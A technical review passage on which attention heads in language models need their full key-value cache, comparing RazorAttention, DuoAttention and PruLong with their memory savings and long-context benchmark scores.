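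A local head puts most of its attention on nearby tokens. In *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) count a head as local if at least 60% of its attention falls on the first 16 tokens and the most recent 112 combined. They measure where the head attends, whereas the streaming definition concerns what happens to the model when the head can no longer attend to the tokens in between. Because their local window includes the sinks, a head that attends mostly to the first token also counts as local.

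### Idle heads

A head that attends mostly to the first token may never use distant text, or it may just have nothing to retrieve at that moment. The retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues found mostly attended to the first token in tests where the model made up its answer, so they would have looked like streaming heads to anyone who saw only those tests.

Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but to other tokens on computer code. Setting the head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code and hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. A researcher who masked this head only on Wikipedia text would therefore have missed its function.

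The problem is worse for heads that the model rarely uses. If it uses a head at one token in a thousand, a random sample of 100 tokens has about a 90% chance of including none of the tokens where the head is active.

Donhauser and colleagues measured how much heads change by reapplying their 60% test at every token the model wrote. Some heads in Llama-3-8B were local more than 95% of the time, some were local less than half the time, and the rest switched between local and long-range attention. The researchers could restrict up to 60% of heads to the local window without hurting the results when the labels had to stay fixed, and up to 90% on average when the labels could change at every token.

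They then took a long prompt from a question-answering test and changed only the question, to "Can you describe LLMs in a few sentences?" The model could answer this without the document, and almost every head outside the first layer became local. Someone who surveyed the heads on this prompt alone would have concluded that the model hardly needs long-range attention.

Saving memory depends on fixed labels, because once a head's distant keys and values are deleted, the head cannot use them for later tokens. Relabelling heads at every token reduces computation, but the full cache has to stay in memory.

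Attention to the first token is also an unreliable sign that a head is idle. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 measures of inactivity in 14 models. For each input, they switched off the heads that a measure identified as inactive and checked the model's accuracy on MMLU. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. In eight of the models, the best measure was the size of a head's output relative to the outputs of the other heads in its layer.

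Measuring only attention to the first token missed more than 7% of inactive heads. A head can also be inactive when it attends to several tokens with small value vectors, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that punctuation can act as a local sink. An inactive head that attends to a nearby comma may therefore look like a local head.

Observing a head on ordinary text isn't enough to show that it never needs distant tokens. Researchers have to block its access to distant tokens on inputs where the answer depends on them, and even then the result covers only the kinds of retrieval they tested.

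### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin recorded where all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B attended in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin defined sinks as the start-of-text marker, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token that received more than 5% of a passage's attention. Sinks received 60% of the attention weight, but most heads were rarely idle, meaning that they rarely put at least 90% of their weight on sinks. Half of the heads were idle at fewer than 4% of tokens, though a quarter were idle at more than 22%.

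Oskin then sorted the remaining weight by where it fell:

| Destination of the non-sink weight | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Induction and copying (an earlier occurrence of the current token, or a token next to it) | 5.9% |
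| Structure (sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets) | 5.8% |

The first five rows add up to 52.5%, so about half of the non-sink weight stays within 64 tokens. But when Oskin ranked the categories for each head, distant content words came first in 490 heads, or 48%, followed by the previous token (214 heads), the band from 17 to 64 tokens back (208), and the current token (69).

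These results are compatible because the census divides nearby attention into five categories but puts all distant content words in one. If a head had 20% of its weight on distant content words and 15% in each of the five nearby categories, distant content words would be its largest category, even though 75% of its weight was nearby. In the median head, the largest category held only 23% of the weight. When Oskin merged the categories into broader families, 191 heads were almost purely local, and 674 (66%) mixed local attention with attention to distant content and function words.

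It would therefore be wrong to say that most heads in Mistral-7B attend only to nearby tokens. Many of the 490 heads could still be streaming heads, though, because 65 tokens is not far. A word 100 tokens back counts as distant in the census, but falls inside the 112-token window that Donhauser and colleagues used and the 256-token window in the DuoAttention test. Distant tokens also far outnumber nearby ones. At an average point in a passage, about 900 tokens are distant, so each nearby token receives roughly 20 times as much weight as each distant one.

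Attention weight on distant tokens also doesn't show how much the model uses them. Oskin turned the behaviour of selected heads into simple rules for predicting the next word, and measured how much each rule improved a baseline's agreement with the model. One rule took an earlier occurrence of the current word, chosen by 16 long-range heads, and predicted the word that followed it there. This added about 1.6 percentage points, while always using the latest occurrence added 0.6 to 0.7. A rule based on the 16 heads with the most weight on distant function words added at most 0.14, and Oskin concludes that these words mostly serve as extra sinks.

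Oskin chose the 16 long-range heads separately on each half of the novels, and 13 of them appeared in both selections, all in layers 15 to 22. Oskin equates them with the retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues found, but did not test this by masking them. The rules also test only next-word copying, so they could miss a head that uses distant text for something else, such as keeping track of the subject. All the passages were short, and the shares of sinks and distant content depend on passage length. The census therefore does not show how many of the 490 heads could lose their distant tokens without harming the model.

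## How RazorAttention drops distant tokens and keeps their average

Wu and colleagues suggested dropping most of the cache for heads that don't retrieve. Three months later, in July 2024, a group at Huawei first posted *RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which does this without further training. The method keeps a full cache for about 15% of heads. Every other head keeps the first four tokens, a window of recent tokens, and one artificial token that holds the average of the tokens in between.

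Earlier methods mostly chose which tokens to delete. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, and SnapKV keeps those that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. Both can delete something the user asks about later. Tang and colleagues added two unrelated sentences to an 8,000-token document, one giving Mary's favourite number and one giving Bob's, and asked Qwen1.5-7B-Chat for Mary's number, then Bob's. SnapKV chose its tokens using the first question, and the model got Mary's number right but answered the question about Bob with a row of exclamation marks. With H2O the model failed on both questions, and with RazorAttention it got both right.

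A larger test gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-70B scored 100 on needle tests of up to 32,000 tokens when SnapKV could use the question to choose which tokens to keep, but 69.75 when it couldn't. With RazorAttention, which never uses the question, the model scored 98.33 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

### Heads with a distance penalty

In some models, the design limits how far back a head can effectively attend. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) encodes token order by lowering each attention score in proportion to distance. Each head has a fixed slope l, and a token d positions back gets the score q·k − ld.

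If q·k can never exceed some limit B, a large enough distance must make the attention weight negligible. Tang and colleagues calculate B from the head's query and key matrices and from the weights of the normalisation step before them, which limits the size of the head's input. According to their theorem, a token's attention weight stays below a chosen threshold ε beyond the distance

$$L = \frac{B + \ln(1/\epsilon)}{l}$$

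Suppose B is 10 and ε is 0.001, the threshold RazorAttention used for Baichuan2-13B, an ALiBi model. A head with a slope of 1/2 can then drop everything more than 34 tokens back, while a head with a slope of 1/256 has to keep about 4,300 tokens. This scheme treats heads with a large L as retrieval heads, which an engineer can identify from the weights without running the model.

The proof assumes that the current token's score with itself is at least zero, but a token's query and key are different vectors, so their dot product can be negative. Allowing for a score as low as −B replaces B with 2B in the formula and lengthens the two windows to 54 and about 6,900 tokens. The threshold also applies to each token separately, so with a slope of 1/256, the dropped tokens could together hold up to 26% of the attention even if each held less than 0.1%. These are worst cases, and Baichuan2-13B did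 as well with the shortened caches as with full ones.

### Induction heads and echo heads

Llama, Qwen and most other recent open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Attention scores still depend on distance, but RoPE doesn't apply a penalty that grows steadily with it, so there is no comparable limit to calculate. Tang and colleagues therefore feed the model 2,500 random tokens repeated four times and measure how much attention each head puts on earlier copies. Elhage and colleagues used a similar test to check their account of induction heads.

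In the sequence "A B C … A B", an induction head at the second B attends to C, the token that followed the first B (the induction token), while an echo head attends to the first B (the echo token). Tang and colleagues keep a full cache for the 14% of heads that attend most to the induction token and the 1% that attend most to the echo token. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 143 induction heads and 10 echo heads.

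An echo head would score zero on Wu and colleagues' copying test. In the earlier example of the sandwich in Dolores Park, after the model writes "Dolores", a head must attend to the old "Park" to count as copying, but the echo head attends to the old "Dolores". It is always one token behind, so it copies none of the needle's 10 tokens. It could score only if the needle contained the same token twice in a row.

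Tang and colleagues nevertheless found that echo heads matter for recall. In their tests on inputs of up to 76,000 tokens, Llama-2-7B-80K found the needle much more reliably when both the echo heads and the induction heads had full caches than when only the induction heads did. They suggest that induction heads may depend on echo heads. But they present the results as heat maps, without average scores, and they don't test whether giving full caches to ten other heads instead would help as much.

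Another of their experiments gives some idea of what additional induction heads would have achieved. They gave full caches to different numbers of heads in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and ran the needle test:

| Heads with a full cache | Needle score |
|---|---|
| 1% echo, 5% induction | 69.54 |
| 1% echo, 8% induction | 78.40 |
| 1% echo, 11% induction | 84.55 |
| 1% echo, 14% induction | 86.59 |
| All heads | 87.05 |

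The last 3% of induction heads added only two points, so another 1% would probably have added less than one. If Llama-2-7B-80K behaves similarly, the number of additional heads alone is unlikely to explain a large improvement from echo heads. The table shows that induction heads outside the top 5% together add 17 points, so a much shorter list of heads would not have been enough.

A test on random tokens can't identify a head that uses the meaning of a question to find its answer, because the text contains no questions. DuoAttention, the subject of the next section, also argues against selecting heads by their attention weights at all, and measures the effect on the model's output instead.

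### How much memory the method saves

The recent window covers 4,000 tokens or a fifth of the input, whichever is longer. On an input of 100,000 tokens, a shortened head therefore still keeps 20,000 recent tokens. Ignoring the four initial tokens and the average token, the share of the cache that remains on a long input is

$$0.15 + 0.85 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.32$$

This is a reduction by a factor of 3.125, or 68%, slightly less than the "over 70%" in the paper's abstract. It applies only to inputs of 20,000 tokens or more. At 8,000 tokens, the 4,000-token window covers half the input, so 57.5% of the cache remains.

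The calculation also assumes that every head has its own keys and values. In models with grouped-query attention, Tang and colleagues keep a full cache for a whole group if any of its query heads qualifies. If the chosen 15% were scattered at random among groups of four, about 48% of KV heads would need a full cache, and the saving on long inputs would fall from 68% to 42%. Heads that share keys may well behave alike, in which case fewer groups would need a full cache.

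Tang and colleagues say their results hold up under threefold compression, but they can't have compressed the cache that much for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models they tested. It accepts at most 8,192 tokens, so the window covers about half of even the longest input. The saving would be about 27% if the chosen heads were scattered at random, and at most 43% if they were packed into as few groups as possible.

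The RazorAttention paper measured speed with GLM-9B-1M, a model with a million-token context, on eight Huawei processors. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, decoding was 3.1% faster for a single request and 29.5% faster for ten at once. The smaller cache also left room to serve more requests together, which raised the maximum throughput by 64%.

### The compensation token

Deleting the middle of the text from the other heads reduced accuracy even when the retrieval heads kept everything. Tang and colleagues therefore replace the deleted tokens with what they call a compensation token, whose key and value are the averages of the deleted keys and values:

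$$\hat{k} = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j \in D} k_j, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j \in D} v_j$$

Here D is the set of deleted tokens and N_d is how many there are. The head then counts the compensation token N_d times:

$$\text{output} = \frac{N_d\, e^{\hat{s}}\, \hat{v} + \sum_{j \notin D} e^{s_j} v_j}{N_d\, e^{\hat{s}} + \sum_{j \notin D} e^{s_j}}$$

In this formula, s_j is the current query's score with token j, and ŝ is its score with the average key, which equals the average of the deleted tokens' scores. If the deleted tokens all had the same score, the output would exactly match the full cache's output.

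When the scores differ, the compensation token gets too little weight, because the average of several exponentials is larger than the exponential of their average. *MomentKV* (Li, Li and Lan, 2026) and *SANTA++* (Lee, Pratt and colleagues, 2026) both note that this weight is only a lower bound. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true total is about 1.6 times as large when the standard deviation is 1, and about 7.4 times as large when it is 2.

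The error is far greater when a head attends mostly to one token. Suppose RazorAttention deletes 1,000 background tokens with a score of 0 and one needle token with a score of 10. The exponential of 0 is 1 and the exponential of 10 is about 22,026, so the true total is about 23,026. The average score is 10/1,001, or about 0.01, so the compensation token contributes 1,001 × e^0.01, or about 1,011.

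| | With the full cache | With the compensation token |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the 1,000 background tokens | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Weight of the needle token | 22,026 | 1 |
| Needle's share of the total | 96% | 0.1% |

The background is almost unchanged, but the needle has practically disappeared. The loss is even worse with real inputs, because at 100,000 tokens a single compensation token replaces about 80,000 others.

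Lee and colleagues tested averages over smaller groups of keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their own method keeps the whole cache and uses one key from each group to decide which parts to read. On 8,000-token needle prompts, they estimated attention from average keys and compared it with the model's true attention using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence was 2.83 with about 16 similar keys per group and 2.08 with about four. Most of the detail is therefore hard to preserve even when each average covers only a few tokens.

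Li and colleagues use a more detailed summary, which stores the averages and also how the deleted values vary with the deleted keys, so it can change with the query. For a head with 128-dimensional keys and values, the extra table holds 16,384 numbers, as much memory as 64 ordinary tokens. But in the example above, it would raise the needle's share of the deleted tokens' output only from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The summary is a first-order approximation, which works well when scores differ slightly but badly when one token stands out.

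Their measurements do show why a summary might help. They used H2O to cut 4,096-token inputs to 128 tokens in Llama-3-8B. The deleted tokens had received less than 8% of the attention on average, yet deleting them changed the heads' outputs by more than 20%. Their value vectors pointed in a very different direction from those of the retained tokens, so giving the retained tokens more weight could not compensate.

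### Which heads the average repairs

Tang and colleagues report that the compensation token is critical on the needle test. Their evidence is a pair of heat maps. The one with the compensation token extends to 76,000 tokens, while the one without it stops at 32,000, so they allow a direct comparison only up to 32,000 tokens.

The retrieval heads, which keep their full caches, probably fetch the needle. The compensation token is an average and can hardly preserve the needle itself, so it probably improves the result by correcting the output of other heads, which the model also needs. These heads seem to need a summary of the distant text rather than any particular token in it, which would fit heads that spread their attention over many tokens.

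This is only an inference, and the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. When the distant tokens are deleted, softmax shifts all their weight to the recent window and the first four tokens. The compensation token receives some of that weight instead, which might help even if its value carried no useful information. Comparing it with a token that has the same average key but a value of zero would distinguish the two explanations.

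### Results on long documents

To test whether the choice of heads matters, Tang and colleagues compared their 15% with a random 15% in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. All other heads kept only the most recent 4,000 tokens. The tasks come from LongBench, a collection of tests on long documents, and the preprint and the conference version give different scores for the first one:

| Heads with a full cache | MultiFieldQA-en, preprint | MultiFieldQA-en, conference version | HotpotQA, conference version | 2WikiMQA, conference version |
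|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.94 | 46.94 | 50.96 | 36.36 |
| 15%, retrieval | 45.48 | 46.66 | 50.49 | 36.12 |
| 15%, random | 40.7 | 38.33 | 42.46 | 31.97 |
| None | 40.81 | 37.36 | 42.36 | 31.33 |

The results in both versions support the choice of heads. Protecting the retrieval heads recovers most of the loss, while protecting random heads instead does little or no good. The loss left for the compensation token to repair is 1.46 points in the preprint but only 0.28 in the conference version.

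The preprint is probably the better guide here. The retrieval row in the conference version nearly matches the same paper's results for the complete method (46.66, 50.49 and 36.10), so it may already include the compensation token. According to the accompanying text, a notable gap still remains after protecting the retrieval heads, which fits the preprint's figure better.

The complete method stayed within 0.6 points of the full cache in all four models that Tang and colleagues tested on LongBench:

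| Average LongBench score | Full cache | RazorAttention | H2O | StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 36.03 | 35.87 | 34.16 | 17.00 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 46.15 | 45.97 | 44.29 | 22.29 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35.44 | 34.86 | 32.89 | 9.86 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 36.41 | 36.45 | 35.69 | 16.27 |

The comparison with StreamingLLM, which scored very poorly, is probably unfair. On MultiFieldQA-en, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 18.90 with StreamingLLM but 37.36 with every head limited to the most recent 4,000 tokens. StreamingLLM must have had a much shorter window or some other disadvantage, so we can't use the gap between it and RazorAttention to measure how much the retrieval heads contribute.

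For harder tests, Tang and colleagues doubled the share of heads that keep a full cache to 30% (28% induction and 2% echo). GLM-9B-1M then found needles in inputs of up to a million tokens almost as well as with its full cache. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.15 at 16,000 tokens, compared with 92.07 for the original model, and 85.90 at 32,000, compared with 84.93. However, Llama-3.1-8B has four query heads to each KV head. If the 30% refers to query heads scattered at random, about 76% of KV heads would keep a full cache, and the method would save only 19% of the memory.

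### A retest with shorter windows

Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, also from Huawei, tested RazorAttention's ranking of heads on four newer models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. They converted the lowest-ranked heads to a sliding window of 1,024 tokens and averaged the scores on six needle tasks of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

| Heads with a full cache | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
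|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.7 | 85.5 | 64.8 | 47.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 88.0 | 71.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 37.2 | 11.6 |

The models lost between 28 and 62 points even though a quarter of their heads kept the full cache, compared with Tang and colleagues' usual 15%. This doesn't contradict the original results, because the test covered only the ranking of heads, not the whole method. It used a plain sliding window with no compensation token, and RazorAttention's own window would be more than six times as long at 32,000 tokens. The losses suggest that RazorAttention's near-perfect scores depend heavily on the long window, the compensation token, or both.

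The choice of heads also explains part of the loss. Ghaddar and colleagues compared six fixed rankings, and RazorAttention's was one of the two best. They found better combinations, with the same window and number of full heads, by repeatedly converting sets of heads and testing the model. With 25% of heads in full, these combinations scored 58.0, 72.7, 83.6 and 50.2 on the four models. The search used needle tests, which gave it an advantage on needle tasks, but it also beat RazorAttention's ranking on LongBench in all four models. Ghaddar and colleagues attribute this to interactions between heads. Once some heads lose their distant tokens, others can change their behaviour, so a ranking measured in the intact model may no longer apply.

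## How DuoAttention and PruLong learn which heads need the full context

RazorAttention chooses heads by where they attend. DuoAttention (Xiao et al., October 2024) instead learns which heads to restrict through a short training run that compares the restricted model's output with the original model's. PruLong (Bhaskar et al., June 2025) also learns which heads to restrict, but its training measures how well the restricted model predicts ordinary long documents.

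### Judging a head by its effect on the output

Xiao and colleagues define retrieval heads as those that "significantly alter model outputs when restricted to recent tokens and attention sinks", and all other heads as streaming heads. A head can therefore be a retrieval head without copying anything, as long as the rest of the model uses what it gathers from distant text. A head that attends to distant tokens can also be a streaming head if those tokens have small value vectors or later layers don't use its output, so classifying heads by attention weights alone would get both cases wrong.

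Restricting one head at a time would miss heads that can stand in for each other, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. DuoAttention instead gives every KV head a gate α, a number between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of the head's output:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

DuoAttention learns a gate for each key-value head that mixes the outputs of full and streaming attention. Full attention covers all earlier tokens, while streaming attention covers only the first 128 tokens and the most recent 256 during training. With a gate of 0.8, the model uses 80% of the full-attention output and 20% of the streaming output. Because there is one gate per key-value head, Llama-3-8B has 256 gates, and Llama-2-7B, which uses multi-head attention, has 1,024.

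### Training the gates

Xiao and colleagues insert ten passkeys, each made of 32 random words, at random places in long stories. The model has to repeat all ten at the end. The texts range from 1,000 tokens to a model-specific maximum of no more than 32,000.

DuoAttention compares the final hidden state, the vector from which the model predicts the next token, with and without the gates. The error is the squared difference between the two, summed over the passkey tokens in the answer. DuoAttention leaves out all other tokens because losing distant text would barely affect most of them.

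A penalty on the sum of the gates pushes them towards zero:

$$\text{loss} = \text{squared error} + 0.05 \sum_h \alpha_h$$

Every gate starts at 1, where the two models are identical and the error is zero, so at first the penalty lowers all the gates. As they fall, the hidden states change and the error rises, which counteracts the penalty for the heads needed to recall the passkeys.

A simplified case with one head shows where the gate value α settles. If fully restricting the head would produce a squared error of D, and the change in the hidden state is proportional to 1 − α, then the loss is (1 − α)²D + 0.05α. This is lowest at α = 1 − 0.025/D, so the gate settles at 0.9 when D is 0.25, at 0.5 when D is 0.05, and at zero when D is 0.025 or less.

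The training updates only the gates and keeps the model's weights frozen. It runs for 2,000 steps, with one text per step, and finishes within several hours on eight GPUs.

All the gates train together, so each one reflects a model in which other heads have also lost some access to the context, whereas RazorAttention ranks heads in the intact model. DuoAttention's training still doesn't fully match how the model is used, because a gate of 0.5 keeps half of the full-attention output, while in use each head gets either full or streaming attention.

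### The cut-off is a budget

After training, the engineer chooses what share of heads will keep a full cache. DuoAttention ranks the heads by gate value, gives full attention to the highest-ranked ones, and makes the rest streaming heads. Xiao and colleagues chose 25% for Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct (256 of 1,024 heads) and 50% for a million-token-context version of Llama-3-8B (128 of 256 KV heads).

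These percentages are chosen settings at which the models still did well. They don't show that half of Llama-3-8B's KV heads are inherently retrieval heads, because the same gates would produce 40% retrieval heads if the engineer asked for 40%. The gate values also depend on the penalty weight. In the simplified case, doubling that weight from 0.05 to 0.1 would lower a gate of 0.5 to zero.

The gates do indicate which heads matter more. For example, Xiao and colleagues found proportionally fewer high gates in Llama-2-7B than in the models with grouped-query attention. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) trains similar gates in two small models with 12 KV heads each, uses them only to rank the heads, and then restricts more and more heads, from none to all 12. This produces a curve of accuracy against budget without requiring a cut-off for which heads count as retrieval heads.

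### Two caches, and prompts read in chunks

At run time, each layer has a full cache for its retrieval heads and a short one for its streaming heads. Most layers need both, because ranking heads across the whole model is likely to leave both kinds in the same layer, as *ZigzagAttention* (2025) notes. Xiao and colleagues reorder the heads beforehand so that each kind forms a continuous block. The hardware can then process each block separately and join the results.

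Long prompts usually go through the model in chunks, which limits peak memory. After each chunk, DuoAttention deletes the streaming heads' keys and values except those of the sink tokens and the recent window. For a prompt of L tokens and chunks of K tokens, the streaming heads' computation grows in proportion to L × K instead of L².

Tokens in the same chunk can still attend to one another, so chunk size determines how far back a streaming head can attend while the model processes the prompt. In their long-context tests, Xiao and colleagues used chunks of 32,000 tokens, with 64 sinks and a recent window of 256. Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct has a context of about 32,000 tokens, so nearly any prompt it can accept fits in one chunk, and its streaming heads could attend to almost all of it.

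The test was still meaningful because Xiao and colleagues fed in the last 50 tokens of each prompt as if the model were generating them, using the shortened caches. So for Llama-2, the experiments mostly show whether streaming heads need distant tokens once the model reaches the end of the prompt. They provide less evidence about whether those heads need them while the model is reading the document.

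### Accuracy with a quarter or half of the heads

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, both models did about as well as they did with full caches, at all needle depths and at lengths of up to 1,048,000 tokens for Llama-3-8B. The training texts for that model had at most 32,000 tokens, so the choice of heads still worked on inputs more than 30 times as long. But the test closely resembles the training task, since both require the model to repeat something hidden in unrelated text.

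LongBench is more varied, with 21 tasks that include question answering, summarization and code. Xiao and colleagues compared DuoAttention with H2O, StreamingLLM and TOVA, another method that deletes tokens according to attention, at the same cache budget:

| Average LongBench score | Full cache | DuoAttention | H2O | TOVA | StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 50% budget | 40.08 | 40.21 | 35.76 | 35.55 | 32.26 |
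| Llama-2-7B, 25% budget | 37.52 | 34.49 | 26.84 | 29.78 | 27.80 |

DuoAttention was clearly the best of the four, but the claim of minimal loss fits Llama-3 better than Llama-2, which lost 8% of its score. On SAMSum, a test of summarizing conversations, Llama-2's score fell from 42.10 to 33.10.

Llama-3's slight gain comes from two code-completion tasks, where DuoAttention raised the scores by 6.0 and 7.2 points. The other methods also raised these scores in most cases, so shortening the cache seems to help this model with code for reasons unrelated to the choice of heads. Without those two tasks, the average is 40.2 with the full cache and 39.7 with DuoAttention.

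Restricting heads lowered scores on short prompts only slightly. With half its KV heads restricted, Llama-3-70B scored 79.35% on MMLU, compared with 79.38% for the full model, and 47.09% on MBPP, a programming test, compared with 47.85%. The restricted heads used shorter windows in these tests, with 16 sinks and 64 recent tokens on MBPP. Restricting every head, as StreamingLLM does, reduced the MBPP score to 5.57% at the same budget.

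### Memory and speed

| Largest improvement on one processor | Llama-2-7B, 25% full heads | Llama-3-8B, 50% full heads |
|---|---|---|
| Memory during decoding | 2.55 times less | 1.67 times less |
| Decoding time per token | 2.18 times less | 1.50 times less |
| Pre-filling time | 1.73 times less | 1.63 times less |

These are maximum values at fixed context lengths. As the context grows, the savings get closer to factors of 4 and 2.

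Xiao and colleagues also combined DuoAttention with quantization, which stores numbers less precisely. With 8-bit weights and a 4-bit cache, Llama-3-8B could hold 3.3 million tokens on a single 80 GB processor, 6.4 times as many as the original model. A 4-bit cache takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so most of this gain probably comes from quantization.

### What the passkeys and the training contribute

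To test their method of choosing heads, Xiao and colleagues hid an eight-word passkey at 100 different depths in a 30,000-word text and gave it to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Heads chosen by training did much better than heads chosen by profiling attention, as RazorAttention does. However, both methods used the passkey texts, while RazorAttention uses repeated random tokens, so the comparison tests the general approach and not RazorAttention's exact procedure.

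Training on natural text, with the loss computed over all tokens, also did much worse than training on passkeys. To identify the right heads, the streaming pattern used in training had to include both sinks and recent tokens. At inference, 16 sinks and 64 recent tokens were enough on these tests, and longer windows added little.

A window of 64 tokens may be enough for finding a passkey and answering MMLU questions, but other tasks may need streaming heads to look further back.

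### How PruLong changes the training

Bhaskar and colleagues kept the division between full and streaming attention but changed what the training optimizes, how it represents the choice for each head, and which texts it uses.

DuoAttention penalizes any change in the final hidden state, even one that leaves the model's predictions the same. PruLong instead minimizes the restricted model's next-token prediction loss, so training favors keeping a head's access to distant tokens only if they help the model predict the text.

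PruLong also replaces DuoAttention's gates with binary masks. Each head has a learned probability of receiving full attention, and each training step uses that probability to draw a 1 (full) or a 0 (streaming). Heads therefore mostly train as they will be used, with either full or streaming attention rather than a mixture of the two. Gradient-based training can't adjust a probability through an ordinary random draw of 0 or 1, so PruLong uses the hard concrete distribution, a smooth substitute whose draws are often exactly 0 or 1 but sometimes fall in between.

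The training aims for a chosen share of streaming heads, t, by adding two terms to the prediction loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda_1 (s - t) + \lambda_2 (s - t)^2$$

Here, s is the expected share of streaming heads under the current probabilities. Training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ in the direction that raises the loss, so the penalty for missing the target grows. The target starts at zero and reaches its final value after 800 of the 1,000 steps. At the end, PruLong ranks the heads and fixes each one as full or streaming. Bhaskar and colleagues can apply any cut-off to this ranking, but the ranking works best when the cut-off is near the target used in training, so the target influences the ranking itself.

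PruLong trains on natural documents such as books and code repositories, up to 131,072 tokens long. With about a million tokens per step, the full run uses roughly a billion tokens, compared with at most 64 million in DuoAttention's 2,000 texts.

### The KV footprint

Cache size after pre-filling can be misleading, because a method may first store the entire prompt and delete most of it only when the model starts to answer. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore define the KV footprint as the number of stored entries summed over all steps, divided by the same total for full attention.

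Over eight tokens, the entries stored at each step add up to 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 with full attention. For a head that never keeps more than four entries, they add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 26, so its footprint is 26/36, or 72.2%. An entry counts until the method deletes it, even if the model isn't using it.

SnapKV deletes part of the cache after pre-filling, as does PyramidKV, a similar method that keeps fewer tokens in later layers. For a 100,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, deleting 90% of the cache at that point still leaves a footprint of about 99.8%.

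To give both methods a fairer chance, Bhaskar and colleagues made them delete tokens after every chunk, which they call chunked eviction. The naive version uses the last 64 tokens of each chunk to decide what to keep. The patched version temporarily adds the last 64 tokens of the whole prompt to the end of every chunk and uses those instead.

The critical footprint is the smallest footprint at which a method keeps at least 90% of the full model's score. Setting a minimum score is sensible because a method that saves a lot of memory but ruins the answers is useless, even if other methods do worse.

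### PruLong, DuoAttention and chunked eviction

Bhaskar and colleagues tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 21 datasets with inputs of up to about 120,000 tokens. Some of the datasets test many-shot learning, where the prompt contains many labelled examples and the model has to label a new one. Others are retrieval-augmented tasks, where the model answers a question from a collection of passages, many of them irrelevant.

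| Critical footprint (%), lower is better | DuoAttention | PruLong | PyramidKV, naive | PyramidKV, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 58 | 46 | over 93 | 64 |
| Retrieval-augmented answers | 49 | 37 | 44 | under 34 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 69 | 61 | over 94 | 94 |
| Many-shot learning | 49 | 38 | 42 | under 36 |
| Questions on long documents | 60 | 49 | 62 | under 35 |
| Summarization | 63 | 59 | 53 | 49 |
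| Converting web pages to tables | 87 | 83 | 97 | 97 |
| Travel planning | 91 | 93 | over 98 | over 98 |

PruLong beat DuoAttention on every task except travel planning, where no method saved much. The paper's abstract reports a 12% smaller footprint on recall, but the drop from 58% to 46% is 12 percentage points, or 21% in relative terms.

Streaming heads store whole chunks while the model reads the prompt, so a footprint of 46% also doesn't mean that 46% of the heads need a full cache. On a prompt of 131,072 tokens, a streaming head with the test's 128 sinks and 1,024 recent tokens would have a footprint of about 26% with 32,768-token chunks and about 8% with 8,192-token chunks.

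To explain PruLong's advantage, Bhaskar and colleagues trained both methods on both kinds of text. They then made 70% of heads streaming heads and used chunks of about 8,000 tokens:

| Score | Recall | Retrieval-augmented | Many-shot | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 95.2 | 59.5 | 83.9 | 55.0 |
| DuoAttention, passkeys | 49.2 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 22.0 |
| DuoAttention, natural text | 38.6 | 51.9 | 77.4 | 43.0 |
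| PruLong, passkeys | 65.2 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 23.0 |
| PruLong, natural text | 91.4 | 61.1 | 81.6 | 38.0 |

DuoAttention with passkeys lost almost half of its recall score even though it had trained on recall. The recall tasks here are harder than the usual needle test, since some hide the answer among many similar entries. Also, only 30% of heads kept the full context, well below the 50% that Xiao and colleagues used for a similar model. Training on natural text made DuoAttention's recall even worse, as Xiao and colleagues also found, but it greatly improved PruLong's recall. So whether natural text is good training material depends on what the training optimizes.

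With the same passkeys, PruLong's recall was 16 points higher than DuoAttention's. That gain must come from the next-token loss, the binary masks, or other differences in training, but the experiment can't separate them. The choice of natural text also matters a great deal, since PruLong's recall was only 21.6 with a dataset made to teach models to follow instructions on long documents.

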